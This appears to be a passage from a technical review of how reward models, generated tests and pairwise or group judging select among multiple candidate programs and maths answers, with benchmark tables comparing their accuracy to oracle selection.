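Shum and colleagues obtained larger gains than those reported for earlier ORMs, without running any tests. They trained their final ORM, SWE-RM, on about 100,000 attempts. The table compares it with older scorers on the same pools of 32 attempts per task. Agentless and DeepSWE are earlier software repair systems, and DeepSWE has both a test-based scorer and an ORM.

| Scorer | Qwen3-Coder-Flash | Qwen3-Coder-Max |
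|---|---|---|
| None (one attempt) | 51.6% | 67.0% |
| Agentless, tests | 52.6% | 65.0% |
| DeepSWE, tests | 54.6% | 67.6% |
| SWE-Gym, ORM | 51.2% | 65.4% |
| DeepSWE, ORM | 53.2% | 66.2% |
| SWE-RM, ORM | 62.0% | 74.6% |

With the stronger agent, Max, three of the four older scorers did worse than a single attempt. SWE-RM beat a single attempt by 7.6 points with Max and by 10.4 points with the weaker agent, Flash. The main results do not include pass@32, so the share of the oracle's gain that SWE-RM recovered is unknown. It must be at least 23% for Max and 21% for Flash, because an oracle could at most solve every task.

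Much of SWE-RM's advantage may come from the length of text it can read. Shum and colleagues varied this limit and measured accuracy with 32 attempts:

| Longest attempt the ORM can read | Attempts it can score | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 16,000 tokens | 0.5% | 66.8% |
| 32,000 tokens | 12.5% | 67.4% |
| 64,000 tokens | 88.3% | 70.6% |
| 128,000 tokens | 99.5% | 73.0% |
| 256,000 tokens | 100% | 74.4% |

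At the shortest context limit, the ORM could score almost no attempts, and accuracy was about the same as for one attempt by the stronger agent. The SWE-Gym ORM has a limit of 32,000 tokens and DeepSWE's has 76,000, so the comparison with SWE-RM partly reflects how much of each attempt fit within their limits.

Two of the team's early ORMs were almost equally good at reranking, but when used as a training reward, one led to steady improvement and the other made training collapse. Both were trained on the same number of attempts, about 20,000. The ORM that led to improvement had two successes for every failure in its training set, drawn from several agents and collections of tasks. The other had four failures for every success, and all its attempts came from one collection of tasks and from a model other than the agents being reranked. Because the training sets differed in several ways, the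 comparison does not show which difference caused the collapse.

Learned scores and tests also worked well together as a training reward. An agent trained only on test results solved 51.8% of SWE-bench Verified with a single attempt. Adding SWE-RM's score to the reward raised this to 54.8%. The score distinguishes between attempts that all pass or all fail the tests, which test results alone cannot do. An agent trained only on SWE-RM's score improved faster at first but ended up weaker, probably because some of the scores were wrong.

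### Choosing short programs by testing them

When good tests are available, they can recover most of the possible gain without a trained scorer. In *Fewer Bits, More Tries*, Galanti, Susskind and Malach (2026) drew 50 programs per task from Qwen3.6-27B and ran them on tests separate from the hidden ones. Among the programs that passed, they chose the one with the highest average log-probability per token under the generator.

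On LiveCodeBench, a set of contest problems, selection raised the share of tasks solved from 16.8% with one attempt to 34.3%, the same as the oracle. On BigCodeBench, a set of Python tasks, selection recovered 91% of the possible gain. It recovered 52% on HumanEval+ and 56% on MBPP+, which have many more hidden tests than HumanEval and MBPP. BigCodeBench has no public tests, so its test suite was split in two, with one part used for selection and the other for grading. Real users often wouldn't have tests this similar to the hidden ones.

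Galanti and colleagues therefore also had the generator write the tests. They then used CodeT, which groups programs that behave alike on those tests and so brings back a form of voting. The table gives accuracies for a compressed 7-billion-parameter model with 50 candidates.

| Test set | One attempt | Generated tests | Supplied tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| MBPP+ | 71.6% | 78.6% | 79.9% |
| HumanEval+ | 80.0% | 83.5% | 87.8% |
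| LiveCodeBench | 16.1% | 28.0% | 31.4% |
| BigCodeBench | 46.3% | 53.5% | 67.9% |

Generated tests gave 84% of the improvement that the supplied tests gave on MBPP+, but only a third on BigCodeBench. To find out why, the team drew 500 candidates per task and calculated the best accuracy that any selector could reach using only the generated tests' results. CodeT fell 4.3 to 7.7 points short of this limit, and the limit was 5.4 to 18.6 points below oracle accuracy. On BigCodeBench in particular, many correct and wrong programs gave identical results on every generated test. A learned score could help there, because it can rank programs with identical test results.

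*Scoring Verifiers* (Ficek, Majumdar and colleagues, 2025) compared generated tests with reward models on the same candidates. Each problem had five candidates, only one of them fully correct, so a random choice would be right 20% of the time and an oracle would always be right.

| Scorer | HumanEval+ problems | MBPP+ problems |
|---|---|---|
| AceCodeRM-32B, reward model | 77.4% | 74.9% |
| Nemotron4-340B, reward model | 76.2% | 75.1% |
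| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, ten tests | 79.1% | 68.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1, ten tests | 83.8% | 77.5% |
| o3-mini, ten tests | 88.2% | 79.9% |

The reward models did about as well as tests written by an ordinary language model, but worse than tests written by the best reasoning models. When DeepSeek-R1 wrote more than ten tests, its accuracy on the HumanEval+ problems rose to 91.6%.

These pools are artificial because the correct candidate was the dataset's reference solution and GPT-4o wrote the others, some of them under instructions to make mistakes. A reward model could therefore score higher by distinguishing reference solutions from GPT-4o's code, which would not help it choose among programs written by a single model.

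### The cost of choosing

Running every test on every candidate can take much longer than scoring the candidates with a small ORM. *Pareto Optimal Code Generation* (Orlanski, Roberts and colleagues, 2026) measured both accuracy and speed. The team trained ORMs of 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters with the pairwise loss and used them to rank programs written by Qwen2.5-Coder-7B. The following results are for the larger ORM with 64 candidates per problem on CodeContests, a set of competitive-programming problems.

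| Method | Accuracy | Programs per second |
|---|---|---|
| Most common program | 2.55% | 64,778 |
| ORM | 6.34% | 22.5 |
| One test, then ORM | 16.86% | 58.4 |
| Ten tests, then most common program | 17.12% | 120.9 |
| Ten tests, then ORM | 18.06% | 65.8 |
| All tests | 20.69% | 2.95 |

The full test suite also defines which programs are correct, so its 20.69% accuracy is also the oracle's. The ORM alone was nearly eight times as fast but solved fewer than a third as many problems. Running ten tests before the ORM improved both speed and accuracy. The tests removed at least 90% of the candidates, which left the ORM far fewer programs to score and fewer wrong ones to select.

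Most of the improvement, however, came from the tests. Once ten tests had removed the obvious failures, using the ORM instead of picking the most common remaining program added 0.9 points and roughly halved the speed. With a 14-billion-parameter generator, the ORM raised accuracy by 2.3 points, from 25.8% to 28.1%, while the oracle reached 32.0%. On HumanEval, the ORM reduced accuracy from 92.5% to 90.1%, although it had not been trained on that kind of problem. The ten tests also came from the suite used for grading, an advantage many real systems would lack.

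Voting beat the ORM on HumanEval, although it generally doesn't work for code. After an automatic formatter standardised the layout, choosing the most common program was right 84.2% of the time, compared with 81.4% for the ORM. HumanEval's solutions are short enough for a generator to write the same one repeatedly.

At cloud prices from January 2026, checking 100,000 CodeContests programs with all the tests cost $28. Filtering with one or ten tests cost $0.63 to $0.69, and filtering followed by an ORM cost $1.30 to $2.40. Orlanski and colleagues studied only single-file Python programs. In large software projects, starting the test environment and installing dependencies can make each run much more expensive, which makes a scorer that needs no execution more attractive.

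Scoring an agent's attempts also takes a lot of computation, because the records are so long. Han, Jin and colleagues (2026) measured this in *LatentSift* for DeepSWE-Preview, an agent that uses Jain and colleagues' combination of an ORM and tests. Generating 16 attempts at a task took about 850,000 tokens. The ORM then read about 827,000 tokens, and writing tests brought the total for selection to about 1,035,000. By contrast, Montgomery and colleagues' small ORM for mathematics added only about 2% to the computation. Token counts overstate how long reading takes, since a model can process existing text in parallel but has to write new text one token at a time.

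Han and colleagues reduced the number of tokens needed for selection by filtering out half of the attempts before the tests and the ORM. Their filter takes the hidden states that the agent already computed while working, compares them with stored examples from successful and failed attempts, and combines the result with a small learned scorer. Token use for selection fell by 62%, to about 392,000, while accuracy changed from 59.3% to 60.1%, a difference of four tasks. With two other agents, the filter saved about half of the tokens, and accuracy was equal or slightly higher.

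Han and colleagues also ran Jain and colleagues' agent with its original ORM. It solved 46.6% of tasks with 16 attempts, although Jain and colleagues reported 49.4%. Han and colleagues generated only one set of tests per task, which may explain part of the difference.

### Competitive programming

A scorer that works through a program before judging it can recover a large share of the possible gain. In *Scaling Reasoning Tokens via RL and Parallel Thinking*, Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained a 36-billion-parameter model both to write programs and to check them. It checks a program by tracing what the code does and trying unusual cases, then judges it correct or incorrect. It learned from about 160,000 programs that the team had labeled by running tests, the same kind of labels an ordinary outcome reward model learns from. By the end of training, about 89% of its verdicts were right.

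A program's score is the number of favourable verdicts it receives. With eight candidates for each of 456 contest problems, accuracy was about 43% with one verdict per candidate and 48% with eight, compared with 54% for the oracle. A single verdict leaves many candidates tied. Extra verdicts separate them and average out random errors, but cannot correct a mistake that the model makes every time. Zhang, Guo and colleagues conclude that the quality of the verdicts limits selection more than their number does.

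Single-sample accuracy was not reported for the early version of the model used in this test. A later version solved about 34% with one attempt. If the early version was no better, one verdict recovered at least 45% of the possible gain, and eight verdicts recovered at least 70%.

Each verdict takes about 10,000 tokens and the later version used about 60,000 to write a program, so eight verdicts would use more tokens than writing the program they judge. With that version, letting the model rewrite a program after an unfavourable verdict was more efficient than choosing among independent programs. At about 160,000 tokens per problem, rewriting reached 49% and choosing reached 45%. With about 500,000 tokens, rewriting reached 55%. Rewriting adds new programs, so the oracle accuracy of the original pool does not limit it.

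The study also provides evidence that reinforcement learning can increase coverage. With 256 attempts per problem, oracle accuracy was about 73% after training on writing programs, compared with 57% to 59% at two earlier stages. Yue and colleagues had found the opposite, with base models overtaking trained ones in large pools. Zhang, Guo and colleagues suggest that competitive programming offers more scope for discovering new strategies. But they compared the trained model with versions that had already been fine-tuned, whereas Yue and colleagues used the original base models.

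### Stronger agents

The latest agents solve so many tasks in SWE-bench Verified that selection has less to add. *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (Kwok, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a success rate of 76.1% for one attempt, 78.2% after selection and 84.4% for the oracle. Selection recovered about 25% of the possible gain, but that was only 2.1 points, or about ten tasks.

Kwok and colleagues use a general language model with no extra training as their scorer, so the result may understate what a trained ORM could do. The model reads two attempts at a time and rates each on a 20-point scale. An ordinary language-model judge uses only the most likely rating, which produced ties in 27% of comparisons on Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks. Kwok and colleagues instead average all the ratings, weighted by the probability the model gives each one, so two attempts whose most likely rating is 15 can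 still get different scores.

The selected accuracy of 86.5% on Terminal-Bench leaves room for improvement. When Kwok and colleagues pooled the attempts of every system on the leaderboard, at least one attempt succeeded on 98.9% of the tasks. Because the pool combines many different agents, 98.9% is not the ceiling for selecting among one agent's attempts.

Training can make a language model much better at judging agents' attempts. Hu and Chong (2026), in *SWE-Critix*, trained a 30-billion-parameter reasoning model to write an explanation and then a verdict on whether an attempt succeeded. Its accuracy on new attempts rose from 57% to 66% after training on examples, and to 78% after reinforcement learning. These figures are for individual verdicts, not best-of-N selection.

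### The results together

The table gives the main results in percent. A dash means that the number is not among the study's main results. When one accuracy is missing, the table gives the share recovered as a limit if the other accuracies allow it. Tests used for selection are labeled "supplied" if they came with the problem or its test suite.

| Study | Generator | Test set, N | Scorer | Single | Reranked | Oracle | Share recovered |
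|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pan and colleagues | Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, fine-tuned | SWE-bench Verified, 8 | ORM | 20.6 | 29.8 | 37.8 | 53 |
| Pan and colleagues | Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, fine-tuned | SWE-bench Verified, 16 | ORM | 20.6 | 32.0 | 42.8 | 51 |
| Jain and colleagues | R2E-Gym-32B | SWE-bench Verified, 26 | ORM | 34.4 | 42.8 | 64.4 | 28 |
| Jain and colleagues | R2E-Gym-32B | SWE-bench Verified, 26 | Existing and generated tests | 34.4 | 43.7 | 64.4 | 31 |
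| Jain and colleagues | R2E-Gym-32B | SWE-bench Verified, 26 | ORM and tests | 34.4 | 51.0 | 64.4 | 55 |
| Shum and colleagues | Qwen3-Coder-Flash | SWE-bench Verified, 32 | ORM | 51.6 | 62.0 | – | at least 21 |
| Shum and colleagues | Qwen3-Coder-Max | SWE-bench Verified, 32 | ORM | 67.0 | 74.6 | – | at least 23 |
| Han and colleagues | DeepSWE-Preview | SWE-bench Verified, 16 | Hidden-state filter, tests and ORM | – | 60.1 | – | – |
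| Kwok and colleagues | Recent agents | SWE-bench Verified | Untrained language model | 76.1 | 78.2 | 84.4 | 25 |
| Orlanski and colleagues | Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | CodeContests, 64 | ORM | – | 6.3 | 20.7 | at most 31 |
| Orlanski and colleagues | Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | CodeContests, 64 | Ten supplied tests, then ORM | – | 18.1 | 20.7 | at most 87 |
| Zhang, Guo and colleagues | Seed-OSS-36B, trained | AetherCode, 8 | One verdict | – | 43 | 54 | – |
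| Zhang, Guo and colleagues | Seed-OSS-36B, trained | AetherCode, 8 | Eight verdicts | – | 48 | 54 | – |
| Galanti and colleagues | Qwen3.6-27B | HumanEval+, 50 | Supplied tests | 89.3 | 93.9 | 98.2 | 52 |
| Galanti and colleagues | Qwen3.6-27B | MBPP+, 50 | Supplied tests | 77.2 | 83.6 | 88.6 | 56 |
| Galanti and colleagues | Qwen3.6-27B | LiveCodeBench, 50 | Supplied tests | 16.8 | 34.3 | 34.3 | 100 |
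| Galanti and colleagues | Qwen3.6-27B | BigCodeBench, 50 | Supplied tests | 26.7 | 67.0 | 70.8 | 91 |

These shares are not a fair way to rank the scorers, because the pools differ in size and quality. Pan and colleagues' ORM recovered 51% and Jain and colleagues' recovered 28%. But when Shum and colleagues tested ORMs on the same attempts by Qwen3-Coder, Pan and colleagues' did slightly worse than DeepSWE's, an improved version of Jain and colleagues'. Their tests therefore give little reason to think that Pan and colleagues' ORM is better than Jain and colleagues'.

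Similar shares of the possible gain can also mean very different numbers of solved tasks. Jain and colleagues' ORM recovered 28% of the possible gain, or about 42 more solved tasks, while Kwok and colleagues' scorer recovered 25%, or about ten more.

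## Why reward models pass over correct candidates, and which scorers do better

Researchers have studied why scorers rank wrong answers above correct ones by varying the scorer's input, the form of its output and the candidates it scores. Scorers that reason before judging, compare candidates directly or read several at once often choose better, but they still fall short of oracle selection.

### Consistent solutions to the wrong problem

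A wrong answer to Jeff's problem might read, "Brad gets 100 dollars and Jeff gets four times as much, so Jeff gets 400 dollars." The arithmetic is right and the steps follow from one another. The mistake is clear only when the answer is compared with the question, which gives 100 dollars as the total. A scorer that mainly checks whether a solution is internally consistent could rate this one highly.

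Xu, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality*, measured how much reward models depend on the question. They used a small Llama model to generate eight answers to each problem in four mathematics sets, and an 8-billion-parameter ORM to select one. They then removed or replaced parts of the ORM's input and repeated the selection.

| What the ORM read | Average accuracy |
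|---|---|
| No ORM (single answer) | 24.8% |
| Question and whole solution | 35.2% |
| Whole solution, no question | 32.2% |
| Question and second half of the steps | 32.2% |
| Question and first half of the steps | 32.6% |
| Whole solution, with another problem's question | 24.0% |

Without the question, the ORM kept 7.4 points of its 10.4-point gain. Xu and colleagues conclude that reward models score solutions on whether they are coherent, not on whether they follow from the problem. But a mismatched question eliminated the gain (last row of the table), so the ORM does use the question when one is present. Solutions also tend to repeat the numbers in the problem, so deleting the question doesn't remove all information about it. The experiment doesn't show how often the ORM picks a coherent solution to a misread problem.

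The ORM also kept three-quarters of its gain when it scored only the first half of each solution, without the final answer. A bad start is apparently enough to rule out many wrong answers. A scorer that relies on the start will be worse at detecting mistakes near the end.

The process reward models in the study depended on the question even less. When selecting from 16 answers generated by a 7-billion-parameter maths model, one reached 67.4% accuracy with the question and 67.2% without it, compared with 64.4% for a single answer. The main results don't include oracle accuracy, so it isn't clear how much of the possible gain any of these scorers recovered.

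### Weak separation within a problem

Landesberg tested a judge on chatbot replies and found that its scores had an overall correlation of 0.47 with the reference scores, which fell to 0.27 once differences between prompts were removed. The judge could score from 0 to 100 but used only about 20 values, and it gave both replies the same score in 66.5% of pairs from the same prompt. When the top replies tie, the system has to pick one at random.

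The judge could break some of those ties when it compared replies directly. Landesberg gave the same judge 7,000 pairs of replies and asked which was better. The tie rate fell from 59.8% to 3.9%, and the share of the gain recovered when choosing between two replies rose from 21.1% to 61.2%. Among the pairs where the separate scores had tied but the reference scores differed, the judge now picked a winner 97.9% of the time and was right in 78.5% of those cases. The 7,000 pairs included 500 easy ones with a deliberately unhelpful reply, which raises both recovery figures.

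Breaking ties alone is not enough, though. Averaging five of the judge's scores for each reply cut the share of prompts with a tie for first place from 99% to 29%, but the judge found the best reply only slightly more often (51.4% of the time instead of 48.4%). Rescaling the scores without changing their order raised the overall correlation by about 23% on average across five judges but left the share recovered almost unchanged.

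Across the five judges, the share recovered rose with the correlation within prompts, from 18.6% at a correlation of 0.23 to 69.4% at 0.70.

Including an obviously bad candidate can hide a judge's weakness at choosing between decent ones. When Landesberg added the deliberately bad reply to each pool, the original judge's overall correlation rose from 0.47 to 0.82 and the share it recovered rose from 21.0% to 67.2%, although it was no better at choosing between decent replies. On 512 problems from MATH, where answers were labeled either right or wrong, the share recovered was about 30%.

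### Pools with one correct answer

A reranker is most likely to miss a correct answer when the pool contains only one. The earlier scorer accepts 90% of correct answers and 10% of wrong ones, then returns an accepted answer at random. If eight of 16 candidates are correct, it returns a correct one 91% of the time. If only one is correct, it returns that one 46% of the time, because it usually also accepts one or two of the 15 wrong answers. The oracle succeeds in both cases. In large pools, most of the oracle's additional successes come from problems like the second case, which helps explain why its lead over rerankers grows with N.

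*V1* describes one such pool, in which Qwen3-4B-Instruct wrote 16 programs for a contest problem about binary strings and only one was correct. When the model rated each program separately, it gave the correct one 8 out of 10 and a wrong one 10 out of 10. When it compared programs in pairs, the correct one won its comparisons and ranked first.

Voting can make selection worse in these pools. *Parallel Test-Time Scaling with Multi-Sequence Verifiers* (Kim, Jang and colleagues, 2026) shows an olympiad-level problem with one correct answer among 16. A small trained scorer ranked that answer first, but a score-weighted vote passed over it because no other candidate agreed with it. Both cases are hand-picked, so they show how selection can fail but not how often it does.

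### Candidates and problems unlike the training data

Unfamiliar candidates may explain why some of Shum and colleagues' ORMs did worse with large pools. An experiment in *V1* bears on a milder version of this problem. It used reinforcement learning to train one 4-billion-parameter model both to write programs and to compare them. One version practised comparing the programs it was currently writing, while the other practised on programs the original model had written before training. The first version did better on all three programming benchmarks. That fits the case for on-policy samples, but each version also wrote its own test candidates, so some of the advantage may come from writing better programs rather than choosing better among them.

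Harder problems are another kind of unfamiliar material. If a scorer trained on answers people can label still works on harder problems, it could help supervise advanced AI on work that people can't check themselves. Sun, Yu and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Easy-to-Hard Generalization* by training reward models on levels 1 to 3 of the MATH dataset's five difficulty levels, then using them to score answers to problems at levels 4 and 5. The reward models improved the choice of answers on the harder problems. With 1,024 candidates per problem and human supervision only on the easier levels, a 34-billion-parameter generator reached 52.5% on MATH-500.

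This result is encouraging, but it covers only a small gap in difficulty. MATH-500 contains all five levels, so 52.5% isn't the accuracy on hard problems alone. Level 3 and level 5 problems also come from the same kind of competition and require many of the same checks, such as whether an equation was rearranged correctly. A proof or large program that no person can follow may fail in ways that easier work doesn't.

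### Reasoning before scoring

An ordinary ORM scores an answer in one pass. In *Generative Verifiers*, Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues (2024) instead trained a language model to write out a check of a solution and then answer Yes or No to whether the solution is correct. The score is the probability of Yes, averaged over several written checks. Writing out the check lets the model redo a calculation before it judges the solution, and these verifiers chose better answers than conventional ORMs did.

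In the later tests by Zhang, Fu and colleagues, a small model that reasoned first likewise beat much larger ORMs on MATH-500. But reasoning doesn't help every judge. When Landesberg had a judge think step by step before scoring replies to 300 chat prompts, its output rose from 6 tokens to 287, but the share of prompts on which it picked the best reply fell from 39% to 35%. The difference is only about 12 prompts and may be chance. Still, chat replies often contain no calculation to redo, so reasoning may add little.

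A judge that reasons about one candidate at a time can still give too many of them full marks. In another pool from *V1*, four of 16 programs were correct, but the judge gave 12 of the 16 a score of 10 out of 10. The system returned a program that passed the examples in the problem statement but was too slow for large inputs. Its slowness was easier to see next to a faster program, but the judge had scored each program alone.

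### Comparing candidates in pairs

The selection method in *V1* has the generator judge its own answers two at a time. It reads both, reasons about them and rates each from 1 to 10. A candidate's overall score is the share of comparisons it wins, with clear wins counting for more than narrow ones. Comparing all pairs among 16 candidates would take 120 calls, so the method works like a chess tournament:

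1. Pair candidates until each has met at least two opponents.
2. Rank them by their results so far.
3. Spend the remaining calls on pairs that are close in the ranking, updating it after each round.

With 16 candidates and up to 48 comparisons, pairwise selection was more accurate than rating each candidate once. On CodeContests, accuracy rose from 66.1% to 73.3% with GPT-OSS-20B and from 39.4% to 46.1% with Qwen3-4B-Instruct. The gains on the HMMT mathematics competition were 10.0 and 6.7 points, but these amount to only three and two problems. For GPT-OSS-20B on LiveCodeBench's contest problems, nearly all the benefit came from harder tasks. One sampled program per problem solved 99.3% of the easy ones, which left almost no room for improvement. On the hard ones, pairwise selection raised accuracy from 40.2% to 63.9%.

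The method also worked on real software faults. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote eight patches for each of the 300 tasks in SWE-bench Lite, then judged them using only the issue description and the code changes. Choosing the first patch solved 26.3% of tasks, choosing the patch with the highest individual rating solved 28.3%, and choosing the winner of the pairwise tournament solved 33.3%. In one task, comparison helped the judge distinguish a patch that fixed a fault at its source from one that fixed it only in a single case. In another, comparison misled the judge because an elaborate patch looked more thorough than a short, correct one.

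Those tests gave the pairwise method more calls, so *V1* also compares the two methods at 64 total calls each. Separate rating used 32 calls to generate candidates and 32 to rate them, while the pairwise method used 16 to generate candidates and 48 to compare them. With Qwen3-4B-Instruct, average accuracy on programming problems was about 33% for separate rating and 45% for pairwise. This is a large difference, although the methods may not have used equal compute, since each comparison requires reading two programs.

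Landesberg got the opposite result in a stricter test on chat replies. Each judge either scored four replies separately or compared all six pairs. GPT-4.1-mini recovered 26.2% of the possible gain with separate scores and 12.3% with pairs, and GPT-5 recovered 79.8% and 68.6%. The comparisons also used more than twice as many tokens as separate scoring. The samples were small, at 100 and 40 prompts, but the results suggest that a judge that chooses well between two replies won't necessarily choose well among four. Comparison may help more in code and mathematics, where the judge can focus on a definite disagreement between two different answers.

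Training can strengthen pairwise judging. *V1* compares two models trained with reinforcement learning, one to write programs and judge them in pairs, the other to write programs and rate them separately. When each chose among 16 of its own programs, the pairwise model solved 53.9% of one LiveCodeBench set and the other model solved 47.4%. The pairwise model also led by 7.3 points on CodeContests, but most of that lead may come from writing better programs, since it was already about six points ahead when each model gave only one answer.

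### Reading several candidates at once

Kim and colleagues built a scorer, the Multi-Sequence Verifier (MSV), that uses the whole pool of candidates rather than pairs. MSV is one extra transformer layer, the basic building block of a language model. Its inputs are the hidden states that the generator has already computed for each final answer and the share of the pool that agrees with that answer. The layer passes information among all candidates, within each candidate, and among candidates with the same final answer, then estimates the probability that each candidate is correct. Unlike a vote, which only counts matching answers, MSV can learn when agreement is a good sign and when it isn't.

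The team trained the layer on 64 answers to each of 224 problems, generated by DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, and tested it on the same generator's answers to other problem sets. As a control, they trained the same layer to read one candidate at a time. They also tested GenSelect, in which a language model reads all the candidates and names the best, using the generator as that model. The table shows accuracy in percent with 16 candidates.

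| Scorer | MATH | OlympiadBench | AMC 12 | AIME | Omni-MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (single answer) | 67.6 | 41.1 | 39.7 | 27.5 | 24.3 |
| Majority vote | 72.1 | 46.8 | 44.8 | 35.7 | 28.0 |
| GenSelect | 72.4 | 50.0 | 45.5 | 35.6 | 29.6 |
| Same layer, one candidate at a time | 72.4 | 49.0 | 52.3 | 43.3 | 31.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 73.8 | 51.3 | 52.8 | 44.8 | 32.3 |
| MSV, whole pool | 74.7 | 51.5 | 54.0 | 46.2 | 32.0 |

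MSV, which reads the whole pool of candidates, scored 1.0 to 2.9 points higher than the control. It was slightly ahead of the much larger PRM on four sets and slightly behind on one. Its lead grew with the size of the pool. With 64 candidates, MSV solved 58.7% of the AMC 12 problems, compared with 55.2% for the PRM. With only four, it had no clear advantage over scorers that read one candidate at a time. The main results don't include oracle accuracy.

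MSV is also fast. It scored 16 finished answers in 0.006 seconds, while GenSelect took about 130 seconds and chose worse answers. GenSelect probably did poorly largely because its judge was the same 1.5-billion-parameter model that wrote the answers. MSV can even run while the answers are still being written. A version that checked intermediate answers and stopped as soon as one scored high enough matched the other scorers' best accuracy on MATH with less than half as many tokens.

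MSV depends less than voting does on matching answers correctly. Kim and colleagues replaced the program that decides whether two answers are equivalent with one that decides at random, in both training and testing. With 64 candidates, MSV's accuracy on Omni-MATH fell from 34.8% to 33.6%, while a score-weighted vote fell from 32.1% to 24.6%, about the same as a single answer. MSV therefore looks promising for code, where matching is hard, but the team tested it only in mathematics.

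An ordinary language model can also read several candidates together. Buvanesh, Rouissi and colleagues (2026) propose a simple way to do this, called Scorpio, in *On the Limits of Test-Time Compute for Self-Evaluation*. Scorpio randomly splits the pool into groups of four and has the generator reason about each group and rate its members. It then repeats this with new groups and averages each candidate's ratings.

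One competition problem shows why rating answers in groups can help. The task is to find the smallest possible product of three positive numbers. The correct answer is 1/576, but 67 of GPT-OSS-20B's 128 answers gave 576 and only 45 were correct, so majority voting would have returned 576. The wrong solutions assume that all three numbers are greater than 1. When the judge rated one of these wrong solutions alone, it gave 10 out of 10 in 19 of 20 attempts. When it rated the same solution in random groups of four, the average score was 2.6. In one of those groups, the disagreement between answers led the judge to check for the cause and identify the unjustified assumption.

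Buvanesh and colleagues compared the methods at equal dollar cost, counting both writing and judging 128 candidates. On HMMT problems and a set of puzzles, Scorpio's best accuracy was 2 to 7 points above the better of separate rating and the *V1* tournament, and it matched that method's best result for 17% to 41% less money. On LiveCodeBench, all three reached about the same accuracy. Scorpio also beat LLM-as-a-Verifier, the method of Kwok and colleagues, by 8 points on HMMT and equalled it on LiveCodeBench at two-thirds of the cost. Larger groups were not always better, because the judge made more systematic mistakes on LiveCodeBench when it judged eight programs at a time.

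The two teams disagree about how to pair candidates. In *V1*, which used pools of 16, pairing candidates with similar scores gave 76.3% on LiveCodeBench and random pairing gave 72.5%, a difference of five problems. Buvanesh and colleagues, using pools of 128, found that rankings stabilized faster with random pairs, probably because close contests are harder to judge consistently. However, the tournament made fewer systematic mistakes on LiveCodeBench, so each approach may have advantages.

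A model that reads several candidates can also write a new answer from them, but it can lose correct answers in doing so. In *V1*, the share of problems with at least one correct program fell with each round of this rewriting. Buvanesh and colleagues found that starting with 128 programs instead of 8 lowered final accuracy by 6 points, because rare faults could spread from round to round. Using Scorpio to discard the lower-scoring half of the pool after each round reversed the decline. Selection therefore still matters when the system writes new answers from its candidates.

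### How far these scorers remain from the oracle

The selection gaps below come from studies that report both accuracies for the same pool. The pools differ in difficulty, so the gaps don't show which method is better.

| Scorer | Generator | Test set | N | Gap, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang, Guo and colleagues' eight verdicts | Seed-OSS-36B | AetherCode | 8 | about 6 |
| LLM-as-a-Verifier | Recent agents | SWE-bench Verified | – | 6.2 |
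| *V1* tournament | GPT-OSS-20B | LiveCodeBench v6 | 8 | about 5 |
| *V1* tournament | GPT-OSS-20B | LiveCodeBench v6 | 128 | about 11 |
| Scorpio | GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3.5-4B | Average of six tests | 128 | 14.3 |
| Scorpio | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 8 | about 9 |

The tournament's gap roughly doubled between 8 and 128 candidates, although the judging budget was large enough in both cases for accuracy to level off.

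Buvanesh and colleagues explain why more judging stops helping. Take one correct and one wrong answer to the same problem, and let p be the probability that the judge scores the wrong one at least as high. Averaged over all such pairs, p is the ranking error. It can be split into two parts:

p = p² + p(1 − p)

The first part is the squared bias and the second is the variance. If the judge misranks a pair 20% of the time, the parts are 0.04 and 0.16, so most of the error is inconsistency. If it misranks a pair 95% of the time, they are about 0.90 and 0.05, so nearly all of the error is bias.

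Averaging more ratings helps with the first pair but hurts with the second. As ratings accumulate, p moves towards 0 if the correct answer gets the higher rating on average, and towards 1 if the wrong answer does. With unlimited ratings, the error rate would equal the share of pairs in which the wrong answer has the higher average rating. An ordinary ORM is already at this limit because it gives the same answer the same score every time. Its error is all bias, so running it again changes nothing.

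Doubling the number of Scorpio's rating rounds from 10 to 20 reduced the variance by 19% to 28% but changed the squared bias by at most 8%. After 20 rounds, bias made up 66% to 87% of the ranking error, and the team estimates that its share would reach 91% to 99% with unlimited rounds. Ranking error counts every pair equally, so these percentages don't translate directly into lost accuracy. But accuracy also levelled off, well below the oracle.

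A much stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, had the same problem when it served as both agent and judge. More rounds made its rankings more consistent but did not reduce their bias, and accuracy stopped rising about 9 points below the oracle's. The judge read summaries of the attempts, which may have left out some of the evidence. A better scorer could still improve results considerably with the newest agents. On Terminal-Bench 4, going from one attempt to five raises oracle accuracy by 13.0 points for GPT-6 Astra and by 20.9 points for Claude Fable 5.1.

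Changing the judge did reduce the bias. Buvanesh and colleagues had Qwen3.5-4B write 128 answers per problem and compared its choices with those of other models, using 20 rounds of Scorpio each time. With GPT-OSS-20B as the judge instead of Qwen, accuracy rose from 67.6% to 75.0% on HMMT and from 57.0% to 71.6% on LiveCodeBench. GPT-OSS-20B is the more capable model and, at the prices the team used, also cheaper per token, so a developer might do better to let it write the answers as well. The test also doesn't show how much of the gain came from the judge being more capable and how much from its being independent. A comparison with Gemma-4-E4B gives some evidence that independence helps. On LiveCodeBench, Gemma's bias was about as large as Qwen's, but the two models made partly different mistakes. Gemma correctly ranked 7.7% of pairs that Qwen got wrong, and Qwen correctly ranked 6.2% that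 Gemma got wrong.

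## What the oracle figure does and does not measure

Even the best scorers fall short of the oracle, and better scoring could close only part of that gap. The oracle checks candidates against the answer key, so it also counts as correct lucky guesses, flawed solutions with the right answer, and wrong programs that pass weak tests.

A system answering a new question has no answer key, so users usually can't get the oracle accuracy that researchers measure. Tasks with a reliable checker are the exception. Stroebl and colleagues class proof checkers as true oracles, because any proof that passes is valid. If the checker fails to confirm a valid proof in time, the system can sample another. But the checker guarantees only that the proof is valid for the formal statement. If the problem was mistranslated into that statement, a valid proof may not answer the original question. Wang, Yang and colleagues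 (2025), in *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning*, described this translation as a significant challenge at the time.

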